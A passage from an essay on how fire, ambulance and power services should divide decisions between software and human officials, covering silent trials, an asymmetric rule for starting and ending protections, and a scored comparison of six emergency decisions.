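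There is no agreed way to run such a trial. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published between 2015 and 2025, with widely varying methods and no formal guidelines. Lana Tikhomirov, one of the researchers, says in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) that some of the trials used measures that were not clinically useful. A fire service should therefore write down before the trial what it will measure and what result would make it abandon the software.

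A silent trial takes longer when the danger is rare. Suppose a flashover alarm runs silently at 30 fires where a room ignites and predicts the flashover every time. An alarm that misses one flashover in ten would still have about a 4 per cent chance of catching all 30. A department that sees five flashovers a year would need six years to collect even this much evidence, so departments would have to pool their records.

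A silent trial also cannot show how people will behave once they see the output. In the Swedish trial, people saw the score in about half of the shortages, so the researchers could study how they responded. The researchers kept checking the score against patients' vital signs, and retrained the model early in the trial when it seemed to be getting worse. Few organisations have published evidence of such checks in routine use, according to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how health services manage AI after they introduce it.

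### Starting a protection and ending one

An agency that lacks evidence about a decision still needs a default for who makes it. One candidate is an asymmetric rule that lets a machine start a protective step people can reverse, but lets only a person end a protection or expose people to danger.

The rule is appealing because people tend to notice an unnecessary protection sooner than one that ended too early. If software slows a train for no reason, the driver notices at once and can ask to speed up, but if it wrongly tells residents that it is safe to go home, they may not find out until the fire reaches them. The information that software lacks also matters more when someone is deciding whether to end a protection. For example, a fire may have moved away from a village but left behind a fallen power line that appears in no forecast.

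A needless evacuation also does harm, and a power cut meant to protect people stops the water pumps, phone masts and home ventilators that also protect them. "Reversible" is hard to define too, because restoring power does not revive a patient who died when a ventilator stopped.

Suppose that cutting a town's power without notice gives each of ten residents on ventilators a 1 per cent chance of dying, or 0.1 expected deaths in total, and that a fire started by the lines would kill five people on average. Leaving aside all other harm, the cut saves lives only if the chance of such a fire is above 0.1 ÷ 5, or 2 per cent. If the utility first delivers spare batteries that reduce each resident's risk to 0.1 per cent, the threshold falls to 0.2 per cent. Software that cut the power as soon as the chance of a fire reached 1 per cent would therefore do more harm than good unless the batteries had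 been delivered first.

The first half of the rule should therefore be tightened so that a machine may start a step without approval only if people can undo it before it seriously harms anyone, including people who were not originally in danger. Slowing a train or sending a spare ambulance meets this condition, but evacuating a town does not.

The second half, which lets only people end protections, is easier to defend, but it has a drawback. Officials who fear blame may leave an evacuation in place for days after the danger has passed, while residents sleep in gymnasiums and run out of medicine. If software could start protections and only people could end them, protections would tend to accumulate. An agency can counter this by requiring a named official to review every evacuation order after, say, 12 hours and either renew it with reasons or lift it.

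The rule doesn't help when every choice protects one person but puts another at risk. Sending the only free ambulance to one patient leaves the other waiting, so neither choice is the protective one. In such cases, the agency has to rely on evidence about whether the human or the AI chooses better.

### Six decisions compared

The scores in this table come from the author's reasoning, not measurement, and another reader could fairly change several of them. A score of 2 favours letting the software act without approval, 0 favours having a person decide, and 1 is mixed.

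| Decision | Time | Reversibility | Balance of errors | Local knowledge | Evidence of joint performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a smoke alert | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ranking two waiting patients | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ordering an evacuation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Withdrawing a crew | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lifting an evacuation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cutting a town's power | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

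Time scores 2 when waiting for a person to decide would lead to deaths. Reversibility scores 2 when people can undo a mistake before it does serious harm. The balance of errors scores 2 when acting needlessly is far less harmful than failing to act. Local knowledge scores 2 when people seldom have decisive information that the software lacks. Evidence would score 2 if trials had shown that software alone does at least as well as a person who can see its output. Adding up the scores in a row would be a mistake, because a short deadline doesn't make an irreversible action safer.

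A person should keep checking smoke alerts for now. A control room can recall a fire engine, so a single mistaken dispatch does little harm, but nobody has published how many there would be without a human check. If no analyst responds within two or three minutes, the software could send its highest-confidence alerts straight to the dispatcher, who can still decide not to send anyone.

Of these decisions, only ranking two low-priority patients has been tested in a randomised trial, but it still scores only 1 because the estimate for software alone was calculated later. A service that wants to test software against dispatchers could start with cases where the software's confidence is high and a dispatcher has ruled out any decisive local fact.

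Adding up the scores would be misleading for the decision to withdraw a crew, which scores 2 for time but 0 for local knowledge and 0 for evidence. Because of those zeros, the flashover alarm should remain a warning for now.

Ordering and lifting an evacuation differ less than the asymmetric rule implies, because both usually leave time for a person to ask about roads, patients and crews. The software can wake the official at night and tell residents to pack. But if a fire could reach the village within 20 minutes, ordering an evacuation would score 2 for time, so the agency should decide before fire season whether the software may issue the order if no official answers. Lifting an evacuation is almost never that urgent, and a mistake can send families back into the fire's path, so a person should always make that decision.

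Who should decide to cut power depends on the scale of the cut. Circuit breakers already disconnect a faulty line in a fraction of a second, and an engineer shouldn't have to approve each disconnection. A named person at the utility should decide whether to cut off a whole town ahead of a windstorm, and usually has a forecast hours or days in advance. This decision scores 1 for local knowledge because the utility can record the most important fact, who depends on electricity to stay alive, before the season starts. If that list is out of date, the person deciding has no better information than the software uses, and someone has to update the list by phone.
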